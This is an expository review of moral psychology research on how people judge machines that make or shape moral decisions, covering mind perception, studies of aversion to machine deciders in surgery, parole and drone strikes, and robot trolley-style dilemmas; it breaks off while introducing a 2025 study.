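# Machines as moral agents: how people judge machines that make or shape moral decisions

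## What it means to treat a machine as a moral agent

Computer programs now help make decisions that people have long treated as moral. When someone offers a kidney to a relative but is a poor match, the pair can enter a database, where an algorithm searches for exchanges with other pairs and weighs patients' claims against each other. A self-driving car that keeps slightly to one side of its lane shifts risk among a cyclist on its left, its own passenger and a truck driver on its right. In some US courts, the COMPAS program supplies a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be rearrested or to miss a court date.

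Psychologists study how people judge such machines: whether they accept that a machine decides at all, what they want it to choose, and whom they blame afterwards. This work belongs to moral psychology. Malle and Robbins distinguish two senses of that term in *Modern Moral Psychology*. Philosophers use it for a branch of moral philosophy that asks conceptual questions about the psychological basis of morality, often to work out how people ought to judge. Psychologists and anthropologists use it for the empirical study of how people do judge, which includes the experiments on machines.

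### Agents and patients

A moral agent is someone or something whose actions affect others and whom people judge to act rightly or wrongly. A moral patient is someone or something that an agent can wrong or benefit. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is a patient but hardly an agent, since anyone can wrong it and nobody holds it to account. When an algorithm ranks candidates for a kidney, it has the role of moral agent and the candidates are the moral patients.

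That last sentence does not mean that the algorithm has a conscience or a will, though it can sound that way. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) use "agent" and "patient" to organise experimental findings. They take no position on whether machines really are either, and they do not assume that ordinary people sort machines into these two categories. They admit that being angry at a machine may look bizarre, since neither anger nor punishment means anything to it. But people do get angry at machines, and experiments can measure that anger.

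### Implicit and explicit moral machines

Some machines come under moral judgment only because they make mistakes. A diagnostic program contains no rule about right and wrong, but a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient. Bonnefon and colleagues call such a program an implicit moral machine. An explicit moral machine must trade one person's interests against another's even when it works perfectly. An organ-matching algorithm is an example, because there are fewer kidneys than candidates and any ranking leaves some people waiting. A self-driving car is both implicit and explicit, because it can crash through error and also spreads risk among road users with every move it makes.

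The philosopher James Moor proposed this vocabulary in 2006 and meant something narrower by "implicit". *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) ranks the kinds of agent. At the lowest level, ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design, such as a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can process ethical information and work out what to do when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. In this ranking, the erring diagnostic program is closer to an impact agent than to an implicit one, and the organ-matching algorithm, which applies priorities that people set for it, falls well short of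 what Moor hoped explicit agents would do. The looser usage of Bonnefon and colleagues has become convenient for sorting experiments, because the two kinds of machine raise different questions.

With an implicit machine, people mostly care how often it fails and whom the failures affect. Their standards can be strict. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a survey in which a representative German sample estimated that human experts get 20 to 30 per cent of predictions about loan default or reoffending wrong, which is probably an underestimate, but demanded an error rate below 10 per cent from a machine. With an explicit machine, a low error rate is not enough, since people can disagree about which priorities are right.

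### How much mind people see in a machine

How far people hold a machine to account may depend on how much mind they see in it. Psychologists call this mind perception, and the standard way of measuring it comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website read about thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responds to people with gaze, facial expression and babble. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, marking on a five-point scale which of the two had more of it. The researchers collected 2,399 completed surveys and looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters.

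The capacities fell into two groups. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others. Agency, the perceived capacity to think, plan and act, included self-control, memory, planning and morality. Gray and colleagues (*Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, 2007) worded morality as "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing". People rated God high on agency and low on experience. They rated Kismet's agency as moderate, between that of the chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl, and its experience as about equal to the dead woman's.

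These two dimensions, agency and experience, correspond to the moral agent and the moral patient respectively. The more agency a character had, the more respondents thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). The more experience it had, the more painful they thought it would be to harm it (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). Each correlation is based on only thirteen characters, and experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while agency accounted for 8 per cent. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, think it premature to conclude from such data that people see mental life as having two core components. The two dimensions are still useful for describing how people distinguish a robot from a baby.

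More recent machines complicate the link between agency and accountability. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 Americans rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities from 0 to 100. All of the AI systems scored low on experience, with a robot puppy highest at 17 and ChatGPT no better than a rock. Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, had the highest agency score of the AI systems, 39, but ranked fairly low on moral agency. Tesla's Full Self-Driving car ranked highest of them on moral agency, at 55, which is statistically level with a chimpanzee and far below an adult human's 94. Perhaps this is because a car can kill someone and a board-game program can't. Bigman, Waytz and colleagues (2019), in *Holding Robots Responsible*, had expected capacity for harm to matter, along with perceived awareness, intention and free will.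 The measure may also contribute, because half of the moral agency score came from asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and respondents might have answered with the victim in mind more than the machine.

### What the machine does, and what people are judging

"Letting a machine decide" covers several arrangements. A machine may only supply a score, which a judge can weigh or ignore. It may recommend an action and leave the decision to a human. It may decide under supervision, as when a car steers itself while a driver watches the road and stands ready to take over. Or it may decide alone. Which of these arrangements people will accept depends on more than the machine's competence. Moor gives the example of a robot that could competently choose someone's dinner, when she would still reasonably rather choose it herself. He thought people might accept a robot's decisions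 in disaster relief, if it distributed aid more fairly and efficiently than the humans in charge.

Researchers also ask people different questions about the same machine. They may ask how acceptable it is for the machine to make a decision or take an action (permissibility), which option it should take, how much blame it deserves once harm has followed, or whether people would rely on it (trust). Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, argues that such judgments draw on different information. Permissibility and "should" judgments mostly concern a deliberate act that nobody has yet performed. Wrongness judgments concern a deliberate act that has already been performed and the reasons for it. Blame judgments take more into account: what happened, who caused it, whether the agent meant it, and whether the agent could and should have prevented it.

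Reviewing the evidence in *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) report that people judge wrongness mainly by what an agent wanted and believed, but also consider the outcome when assigning blame and punishment. The same reckless act draws more blame if it happens to injure someone badly. When people ascribe few wants or beliefs to a machine, their answers may therefore depend a good deal on whether the researcher asked about wrongness or about blame and punishment.

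A woman may think it impermissible for a kidney-matching program to make the final decision, yet hold that if it does, it should favour whoever has waited longest. When a transplant goes badly, she may blame the hospital that set the priorities. She may even trust the program's matches more than a surgeon's. These views are consistent, and a study that recorded only one of them would be a poor guide to the others.

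### The sacrificial dilemma

Many experiments use a sacrificial dilemma, a choice in which an agent can save several people only by an action that kills another. In the best-known version, the trolley dilemma, a train is about to kill five people, and someone can switch it to another track, where it will kill one.

Throwing the switch is the utilitarian answer, because utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences for everyone, and one death is a better outcome than five. The deontological answer is that killing the one person is wrong, however many others it would save, because some duties and rights hold even when violating them would bring about a better result. These labels describe the answers and not necessarily the people who give them, since someone can throw the switch without having any theory of ethics.

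People may dislike someone who performs a utilitarian act even when they endorse the act itself. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants thought poorly of the character of someone who wanted to kill one person to save others, although they judged the act to be right. Something similar happens with machines that give moral advice. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) found that people expect utilitarian advice from these machines and distrust advisers who give it.

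### How the experiments work

Nearly all research of this kind relies on vignettes. A researcher writes a short story, produces versions that differ in one detail, and asks readers to judge what happens. In research on machines, that detail is often the agent, so a doctor makes the decision in one version and a computer program makes the same decision in the other. If readers are assigned to versions at random, a difference in their average answers suggests that the detail caused it. But Kupfer and colleagues warn that vignettes are simple and easy to interpret, while real wrongdoing is often ambiguous, especially as to what the wrongdoer had in mind.

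In a between-subjects design each participant sees one version, and the researcher compares groups. In a trolley-dilemma example that Malle reports, some participants said whether switching the train was permissible, and 65 per cent said it was. Others learned what the person at the switch had decided and said whether the decision was morally wrong. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35 per cent should have condemned switching, but 49 per cent did. Because different people answered the two questions, the result doesn't show how many individuals would call the same act both permissible and wrong. Malle also cites two studies that found hardly any difference between ratings of wrongness, blame and permissibility. He suspects that they blurred the distinction by asking about acts already done and by using rating scales for what people treat as yes-or-no matters, but he concedes that only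 a direct comparison would settle it.

In a within-subjects design, each participant judges several versions. Ladak and colleagues, for example, had every participant rate 13 of the 26 entities. Because each person's ratings are compared with her own other ratings, it matters less that some people rate everything highly, and the study needs fewer participants. But a participant who sees both the doctor and the program can guess what the study is about and may adjust her answers to look consistent.

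To report how large a difference is, researchers often use Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

If readers on average rate the doctor's decision at 60 out of 100 for permissibility and the program's at 50, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups, then d is 10/20, or 0.5. Ladak and colleagues follow a common convention and call a d of 0.8 or more large, one from 0.5 up to 0.8 medium, and anything smaller small, provided it is statistically significant. The two groups' ratings still overlap heavily at a d of 0.8. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of that size means that about 79 per cent of the doctor's readers gave a higher mark than the program's average, compared with about 69 per cent at a d of 0.5.

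Effect size measures how large a gap is, while statistical significance concerns whether a gap of that size could easily have come about by chance. In a big sample, almost every gap is significant. Ladak and colleagues made 325 comparisons between entities on each measure, and at least 90 per cent were significant on three of their four measures, so significance was little help in identifying which gaps were worth noticing. Comparing d across designs is also risky, because some within-subjects studies divide the gap by the spread of each person's own difference between versions, which is often narrower than the spread of the ratings themselves. If the two sets of ratings in the example came from the same people and correlated at 0.8, the same ten-point gap would yield a d of about 0.79.

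### Whose values, and how to find them out

Somebody has to give an explicit moral machine its priorities. Value alignment means making a machine's choices fit human values. Bonnefon and colleagues divide psychologists' part of this task into three questions: whom to ask, how to ask, and what to do with the answers.

Ethicists are an obvious group to ask, but they have biases and disagree with one another. Developers know what the machine can do, but they also need to please customers. Members of the public will buy the machine or live alongside it, and their interests also differ. For example, a pedestrian bears some of the risk from a self-driving car she didn't choose to buy.

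Surveys about how machines should make moral decisions are hard to design, partly because of the number of scenarios involved. A kidney-allocation algorithm may balance up to a dozen considerations, and each one a survey includes multiplies the scenarios it would have to cover. Wording also matters, since people asked what a self-driving car should do may answer differently from people asked what they would want as its passengers.

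Bonnefon and colleagues suggest deciding what to do with the answers by looking at how far experts and the public each agree among themselves. If experts agree and the public is divided, policy should probably follow the experts, who then owe the public an explanation it can understand. The case is harder if the public agrees on the opposite of what experts recommend, though research may show that the popular view rests on bias. If experts reasonably disagree, a public consensus might decide the matter, but only if it holds up across different methods and groups of people and does not merely express a majority's prejudices. The proposal gives no guidance for cases where both experts and the public are divided over a machine's priorities.

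## Nine studies of whether machines may make moral decisions

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Bigman and Gray tested whether people will let machines make moral decisions at all. They ran nine numbered studies with people in the United States and Canada, most of whom took short online surveys for 20 or 30 cents. By the psychologists' definition, people are averse if they find a moral decision less acceptable when a machine makes it than when an adult human does. A low rating for the machine is therefore not enough to show aversion, because a human might have received the same rating for the same decision.

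To measure permissibility, Bigman and Gray asked participants how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that it was appropriate for the decider to make such decisions, that the decider should be the one to make them, and that the decider should be banned from making them (reverse-scored). In the first study, all participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half that an autonomous computer program would. Permissibility averaged 2.80 for the program and 4.33 for the driver, a difference (d = 1.60) twice the conventional threshold for a large effect.

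In the second study, either a supercomputer called CompNet or a state committee decided whether to release convicts on parole. CompNet averaged 1.80 and the committee 3.42 (d = 1.61). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the committee consisted of legal and mental health experts and community representatives, while CompNet had no particular knowledge of parole. Participants also read that parole depends partly on the convict's remorse and the emotional testimony of victims, which could have led them to think a computer is unsuited to the decision. The driving study has neither problem and found a gap of the same size.

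| Decision | What participants knew of the outcome | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Nothing | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole | Nothing | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Risky surgery | The child died | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Drone strike | It missed the terrorist and killed four children | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| Drone strike, repeated | Either the failure above or a success | 1.90 | 3.53 |
| Risky surgery, repeated | The child recovered | 2.71 | 3.43 |

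### Why the outcome matters

Participants in the first two studies never learned what the human or machine decided, so they may have given machines low ratings only because they assumed a machine would choose badly. If so, better machines would get higher ratings. To test this, Bigman and Gray wrote stories in which the human and the machine make the same decision with the same outcome.

In the surgery story, a car has hit a child called Jason and damaged his spinal cord. An operation could prevent permanent paralysis but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. In the military story, either Colonel Jones or CompNet orders a missile strike on a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb, and the missile kills four children on their way to school. Participants still rated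 it less permissible for the machine to make the decision than for the human, although both had done the same thing.

Bad outcomes might worsen people's opinion of machines in particular, so two further studies included good outcomes. When the drone strike killed the terrorist and only slightly injured some bystanders, participants became more favourable to both deciders, and the gap between them did not shrink reliably. When Jason recovered, HealthComp scored 2.71 and Dr Jones 3.43 (d = 0.62). HealthComp's score was slightly below the 2.81 that Dr Jones received when Jason died. This comparison is rough because the two scores come from different groups of participants, who read somewhat different descriptions.

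These studies show that people don't object merely because they expect the machine to choose differently in the case at hand. They are weaker evidence that results don't matter, because participants judged whether the decider should make decisions of this kind, and one success is a poor guide to how the next patient will fare. Participants may also assume that Dr Jones has years of training without assuming anything similar about HealthComp.

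### Does a lack of mind explain the aversion?

Bigman and Gray suspected that people object to machines because machines seem to lack a full mind, so in the parole, surgery and drone studies they also asked participants to rate the decider's agency and experience, the two dimensions of mind perception. After the failed drone strike, participants rated Colonel Jones 3.62 out of 5 for agency and 3.28 for experience, and CompNet 2.63 and 1.16.

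Bigman and Gray then ran a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through another variable and a part that does not. In the failed drone strike, for example, they coded the machine as 1 and the human as −1, so each coefficient for the decider is half the corresponding gap between machine and human.

The first step is to estimate the decider's total effect on permissibility (*c*), which is −0.64, half of the 1.28-point gap between CompNet and the colonel. The second step is to estimate the decider's effect on each mind rating, which is −0.49 for agency (*a*₁) and −1.05 for experience (*a*₂).

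In the third step, a regression predicts permissibility from the decider and both mind ratings at once. It estimates how much permissibility rises with each extra point of agency (*b*₁) or experience (*b*₂) when the other predictors stay fixed, and what effect of the decider is left over (*c*′). The published figures imply that *b*₁ was about 0.20 and *b*₂ about 0.41. Multiplying each *a* by its *b* gives the indirect effects, and the parts add up to the total:

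$$c = c' + a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2$$

$$-0.64 = -0.11 - 0.10 - 0.43$$

Perceived experience statistically accounts for about two thirds of the gap, and perceived agency for about a sixth. The remaining −0.11 is too small to distinguish from zero. To check that the indirect effects were not flukes, Bigman and Gray drew 5,000 new samples at random from their data, repeated the calculation in each, and found that the middle 95 per cent of the results excluded zero for both agency and experience.

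The calculations hold up, but they can't establish which way the influence runs between mind and permissibility. Participants were randomly assigned to read about CompNet or the colonel, so the decider did cause the differences in both ratings. Random assignment doesn't show how the two ratings affect each other. People may refuse a machine the decision because they think it has no mind, or they may dislike the decision and therefore rate the machine lower on everything else. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because participants credited the deciders with more mind when the drone strike succeeded (2.89 on average) than when it failed (2.56). A successful strike is no evidence that the colonel can feel pain, so the ratings of mind seem to partly reflect general approval.

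Study 6, where Jason recovers, also found no clear evidence that experience mediated the effect. The indirect effect through agency was −0.33 and clearly different from zero, while the one through experience was −0.18, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.12. This does not rule out an effect through experience, since the interval also contains −0.37, the estimate from the study in which Jason died. The Study 6 estimate is imprecise because nearly everyone gave the machines close to the lowest possible mark for experience. Once the regression includes the decider, the experience ratings therefore add little information among readers of the machine version.

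A better test is to change how much mind people see in a machine and check whether their permissibility ratings change too. In Study 8, 240 participants listened to a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat computer voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it could feel. The expressive version raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but the difference in permissibility (2.43 against 2.29) could easily be chance.

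Bigman and Gray suggest that two effects cancelled out. In their analysis, the expressive voice made HealthComp more acceptable by increasing its perceived agency and experience, but also made it less acceptable in some other way, perhaps because a machine that seems to feel is unnerving. This is possible, but they proposed it only after seeing the result. The manipulation was also fairly weak, because even the expressive HealthComp scored below 2 out of 5 for experience. The most direct test of the theory for machines therefore neither supports it nor firmly refutes it.

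The theory has stronger support when the decider is human. In an additional study of 485 people, the decider was always Colonel Jones, and Bigman and Gray varied how they described his mind. Participants found his decision more permissible when he was described as having high agency (3.27 against 2.71) and high experience (3.24 against 2.76). This is causal evidence that both dimensions matter for a human decider. It may not carry over to machines, because a lack of feelings is normal in a computer but unusual and alarming in a colonel.

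*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) provides newer experimental evidence on agency in machines. British participants read about a fictional system, OmegaAI. In one version, experts confirmed that it had made a breakthrough in vaccine research, and in the other they found it no better than existing AI. The capable version scored 3.65 out of 7 for expected morality, against 2.72 for the other, and 4.63 for trustworthiness, against 3.10. Participants still expected even the capable version to be less moral than an average human. The result suggests that perceived ability to think matters in its own right, although expecting a machine to be moral is different from permitting it to decide.

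### An adviser, or a better expert

Bigman and Gray had more success when they offered people the option of using the machine as an adviser. In Study 7, 100 people read Jason's story and chose who should decide about the operation. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones, and 64 chose Dr Jones with advice from HealthComp. So 68 wanted the machine involved, and 96 wanted the doctor to have the final say. Some people may have chosen the advisory role because it was the compromise among the three options.

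People seem to care whether a human makes the decision, not just whether a human could step in. In three surveys reported in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) told participants either that humans could override the computer or that they could not. This made no significant difference to whether participants preferred computers or humans to decide, even after the researchers added reminders. A machine that humans can override still normally makes the decision, whereas HealthComp as an adviser makes none. This reading is tentative, because the two studies asked different questions.

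Expertise made a large difference in one experiment and almost none in another, and this contrast is probably the most useful finding in the series. In the first version of Study 9, 201 people chose whether Dr Jones or a machine called HealthComp should make a decision about a child's life. When both had a success rate of 75 per cent, 7 per cent of participants chose HealthComp, but 72 per cent did when its rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75.

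In the second version, each participant read about only one decider, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 per cent, and rated how permissible it was for that decider to decide. The higher success rate now had no detectable effect. HealthComp's average rating was 2.49 and Dr Jones's was 2.94. Even with a 95 per cent success rate, HealthComp was rated a little lower (2.63) than Dr Jones with a 75 per cent success rate (2.94), although that difference just missed statistical significance.

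Bigman and Gray's explanation is that a direct choice makes the difference in expertise hard to overlook. Lack of information can't fully explain the result, because people who rated a single decider had also read that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average. But they could rate the machine as impermissible without using that figure or thinking about who would decide instead, whereas people who chose the doctor over the better machine were accepting 20 more failures in every 100 cases.

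A survey that asks whether it is acceptable for AI to decide about surgery may therefore find strong opposition, while one that offers a choice between two deciders with known success rates finds majority support. Both answers can be sincere. A hospital can use the first to anticipate how people may react to news that a machine decides, while the second is a better guide to what they would choose if someone explained the alternatives. Neither predicts very well what a parent would do, since all the participants were judging a stranger's child. Bigman and Gray leave open whether personal involvement would strengthen or weaken the aversion.

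### Other explanations

People may object to machines as moral decision-makers mainly because they aren't used to them. Kramer and colleagues asked participants whether computers or humans should make the decision in each of 18 scenarios, from setting criminal sentences to choosing which advertisements consumers see. Risk-taking, empathy, political views and age did not consistently predict the answers, but familiarity was a better predictor. In one survey, people who had heard more about computers making a given decision were more inclined to leave it to computers in 16 of the 18 scenarios. In the next survey this held in only 7, although the overall relationship remained.

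Such correlations could arise because organisations first introduce computers where people don't mind them, so Kramer and colleagues also tried to create familiarity. They asked 177 people whether humans or computers should select patients for a kidney exchange, which few of them knew anything about. The participants then read a short article on such exchanges and answered again. On average, their answers moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale.

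All versions of the article mentioned that either computers or humans could run an exchange. One version added that computers already ran some exchanges, another that computers were believed to achieve higher success rates, a third included both statements, and a fourth included neither. Readers of both statements moved the most, but readers of neither moved more than readers of just one. Kramer and colleagues suspected that a single piece of evidence made people notice what was missing. In a follow-up, participants who imagined hearing from a trusted authority that computers were already in use moved 0.78 points towards computers. If the same message added that nobody yet had the data to tell whether computers did better, they moved 0.29 points towards humans.

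So familiarity may work largely by suggesting competence, because people assume that nobody would use a machine for this if it didn't work. If so, the effect of unfamiliarity conflicts less with the results on expertise than it first appears to. It also fits the mind-perception account, since a person might see more ability to think in a machine she knows is doing the job. The main experiment had no group that read an article about something else, so some of the shift may come from asking people the same question again just after they have read about computers, although their answers on most other topics hardly changed.

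Another explanation concerns how people think machines reason. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) cites Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) for the view that people see AI as a logical system that pursues the best possible outcome and think morality calls for something more. On this account, a person might refuse to let HealthComp decide because she expects it to treat Jason as an entry in a calculation. Telling her that the operation succeeded would not do much to change her mind, because she objects to how the machine decides.

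Bigman and Gray's studies can't rule this out. Several of their stories described the machine as having "a great capacity for rational thinking" and no compassion. When Bigman and Gray repeated the story of the failed drone strike without that wording, the gap remained (1.65 against 2.77). But in the story where Jason recovers, HealthComp was still described as "an autonomous statistics-based computer system", which is enough to suggest that it calculates. To separate the two accounts, a study would have to describe a machine that lacks feelings but follows strict moral rules whatever the consequences.

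A general distrust of algorithms may well contribute to the aversion when people know nothing about a machine's record, as in most of the nine studies. Morality may even have nothing to do with it. Bigman and Gray included no decisions without moral weight, and they acknowledge that the aversion might be just as strong for those. But other results suggest that people do not distrust algorithms in every case. Participants in Kramer and colleagues' surveys tended to prefer computers for setting a car's following distance and for choosing advertisements, and 72 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants chose HealthComp once it was clearly the better decision-maker.

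### Acceptance since 2018

Americans still find it unacceptable for AI to make life-and-death decisions alone. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 people, representative of the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Between them, they rated 100 uses and treatments of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Launching conventional bombs or missiles averaged 1.34, setting criminal sentences without human review 1.85, and performing surgery with no doctor present 1.90. Deciding asylum cases averaged 2.42 and hiring without human review 2.73. Driving a car with nobody on board averaged 3.43 and sorting emergency patients by urgency 3.75, both a little below the neutral point of 4.

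Participants also ticked which of five qualities applied to each use: that it is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. Eriksson and colleagues could use the share of people who ticked each quality to predict the average acceptability of a use left out of the calculation, and to account for 91 per cent of the variation between uses. That figure probably overstates how well the qualities explain acceptability, because the same people ticked the qualities and then rated acceptability, so someone who disliked a use may have ticked whatever sounded bad. When the researchers gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the five qualities explained 47 per cent of the variation.

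Perceived mind is not among the five, so the survey can't test Bigman and Gray's explanation. Reduced accountability, which their studies did not measure, counted against uses of AI by organisations, over and above risk, and 62 per cent of those who judged AI sentencing ticked it. People may want a human to decide partly so that somebody answers for the decision.

It is harder to tell whether the aversion has weakened since 2018. Eriksson and colleagues did not ask about human surgeons or judges, so their survey cannot be compared with Bigman and Gray's on the gap between ratings of humans and machines. It also uses a different scale and wording, with phrases such as "without human review" that draw attention to the missing human. Americans would presumably rate a human surgeon far above 1.90, so the aversion has probably not disappeared, but the gap could have narrowed a good deal without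 showing up in these figures.

It may narrow as people gain experience with AI. People with more experience of AI judged its uses more acceptable overall (a correlation of 0.22), and the uses people had encountered most often tended to be the most accepted. But both patterns could arise because people try what they already approve of. Few participants are likely to have encountered robot surgeons or AI judges, so becoming more comfortable with chatbots may not make people more accepting of those uses.

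The machine's task may matter more than the passage of time. Nyilasy and colleagues distinguish deciding what is right from moral compliance, which is checking that others follow existing rules. In one of their experiments, either an AI system or a human executive checked that a bank acted ethically. Participants rated the bank higher when the AI did the checking, at 5.24 out of 7 compared with 4.21 for the human, on a scale that combined how appropriate they found the agent's actions with how willing they were to bank there. Two earlier experiments, about the makers of shoes, T-shirts and milk, found smaller differences in the same direction.

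Participants had good reason to doubt the human, since they read that executives' pay depended on profits. They suspected the bank executive of more ulterior motives than the AI (4.36 against 3.02), and Nyilasy and colleagues used a mediation analysis to attribute the AI's advantage to this difference. To confirm this explanation by experiment, they told some participants that the checker, human or AI, had previously put money ahead of ethical guidelines. They expected the AI's advantage to vanish, but it stayed the same size. However, these participants still suspected the human more than the AI, so the experiment did not create the equal suspicion that the test required.

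Their last experiment compared the two tasks directly. A clothing company wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain, and 302 Americans marked on a slider whether a human (0) or an AI (100) would produce the more ethical outcome. When the task was to set the company's standards, the average was 34.5, clearly favouring the human. When the task was to apply standards the company had already adopted, the average was 46.9, too close to the midpoint to show a preference. Asked for their reasons, 52 per cent of the first group and 33 per cent of the second said in some form that moral questions need a human.

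## The runaway mine train: judging a robot, a human and the robot's programmers

Bigman and Gray asked whether a machine should be allowed to make moral decisions at all. Other researchers start with a machine that is already making the decision, and ask what it should choose and how much blame it deserves. Several use a scenario from Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), who presented their paper, *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, as the first to compare people's moral judgments about humans and robots.

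Four miners are riding a train through a mine when its brakes and steering fail. If it stays on its current track, it will crash into a wall and kill all four. A switch can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill a single miner. Some participants read that a repairman is at the switch, while others read that it is an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot".

Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments with a total of 316 people. Participants were more inclined to say that the robot should divert the train than that the repairman should, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for leaving the switch alone. They generally thought it permissible for the repairman to divert the train, yet they blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023), which reviews this work, reports that participants blamed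 the robot about equally for either choice. Participants also thought diverting the train was more wrong than doing nothing for the repairman, but less wrong for the robot.

### Different norms or different blame

An agent-type value fork is a difference between what people think a human should do and what they think a machine should do in the same situation. If 60 per cent of people thought the repairman should divert the train and 80 per cent thought the robot should, that would be a fork. A difference in blame is not a fork, because people could agree that both should divert the train and still find it easier to forgive the repairman for failing to act.

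The 2015 experiments found that people held robots and humans to different norms and also blamed them differently. Later studies of the same kind of dilemma support the difference in blame much better than the difference in norms. Sundvall and colleagues report that when Komatsu and colleagues (2021) compared Japanese and American participants, both groups judged a robot more harshly than a human specifically for doing nothing. Malle and colleagues then ran thirteen studies, published in 2025 as *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports that these studies found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms but blame robots more than humans for inaction. The thirteen studies should count for more than the original two, particularly since some of the same researchers ran both sets.

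But people sometimes judge the human more harshly than the machine. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) described a military pilot, human or AI, who has orders to launch a missile strike that may kill bystanders. Across three studies, people again applied the same norms to both pilots but blamed them to different degrees. According to Sundvall and colleagues' summary of the results, participants blamed the human more for disobeying the order than for obeying it, but blamed the AI equally for either decision. They also blamed the AI less than the human for disobeying.

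People assign little blame to a human who holds back from killing in the mine, but a lot to a pilot who does so. In both cases, blame for the human depends on the choice, while blame for the machine hardly does. This is probably because people can easily think of excuses and duties for a human. A pilot who obeys can say he was following his commander's orders, while one who refuses has broken a duty that a computer program may not seem to have.

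### Do people want utilitarian machines?

The 2015 result is one source of the common claim that people want machines to be utilitarian. The strongest support for that claim now comes from harsher dilemmas than the mine train. The death of the miner on the side rail is a side effect of saving the others, because diverting the train would work just as well if the side rail were empty. In the harsher dilemmas, the victim is used as the means of saving the others, as when someone pushes a man in front of a train because his body will stop it.

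Scheutz and Malle wrote a story of this sort about a human or robotic repairman who uses one person to save four. In their 2014 study of such a case, participants judged the sacrifice more wrong and more blameworthy than inaction, whether a human or a robot carried it out. However, Chu and Liu (2023), whose results Chen and Xie summarise, found that more people thought a robot should make such a sacrifice than thought a human should. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, a 2023 paper on robots' appearance, cites Zhang and colleagues (2022) as finding that people expect robots to be utilitarian more in these high-conflict dilemmas than in milder ones like the mine train.

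Even these results may not show that people prefer utilitarian machines, because in a standard sacrificial dilemma the utilitarian option is to act and the deontological option is to do nothing. Someone who condemns the robot for leaving the switch alone may care about the number of deaths, or may think that a robot that does nothing in an emergency is useless. Komatsu and colleagues argued similarly that people find it easier to understand why a human would do nothing than why a robot would.

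Sundvall and colleagues designed a dilemma without this confusion. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three end up in the sea. The boats have drifted far apart, and a lifeguard, human or robot, has time to reach only the two motorboaters or the fisherman. The lifeguard can't choose to do nothing. Saving the two motorboaters is the utilitarian choice, but they caused the accident.

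In eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people judged the robot more favourably when it rescued the innocent fisherman than when it rescued the two motorboaters. They were much less strict about the human lifeguard's choice. A web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern. In versions of the story where everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally guilty, people instead wanted the robot to save the two. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm stands out in the situation, whether that is saving the most lives or protecting those who did nothing wrong.

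In *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment*, Kneer and Viehoff (2025) found a difference between judgments of machines and humans that is even harder to reconcile with the common claim. They asked people about dividing a scarce resource. According to Chen and Xie, people were more likely to say that an AI should put fairness above total welfare than to say that a human should. Suppose a hospital has too little of a drug, and some patients would benefit from it more than others. A utilitarian would give it to those who would benefit most, while someone who cares more about fairness might want every patient to have an equal chance. On this kind of question, people seem to want the machine to be less utilitarian than the human.

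The claim is therefore too broad. It fits killing one person as a means to save several, but not the cases of the drowning fisherman or the scarce resource. It also confuses what people expect with what they want. People may expect a machine to count lives without wanting it to, just as they expect utilitarian advice from it.

### Bringing the engineers into the story

The stories seldom mention the people who programmed the repair robot. Chen and Xie suspected that this omission leads people to judge robots and humans differently. In August 2025, they gave the mine train scenario to 1,002 US adults, recruited online to roughly match the population in sex, age and ethnicity.

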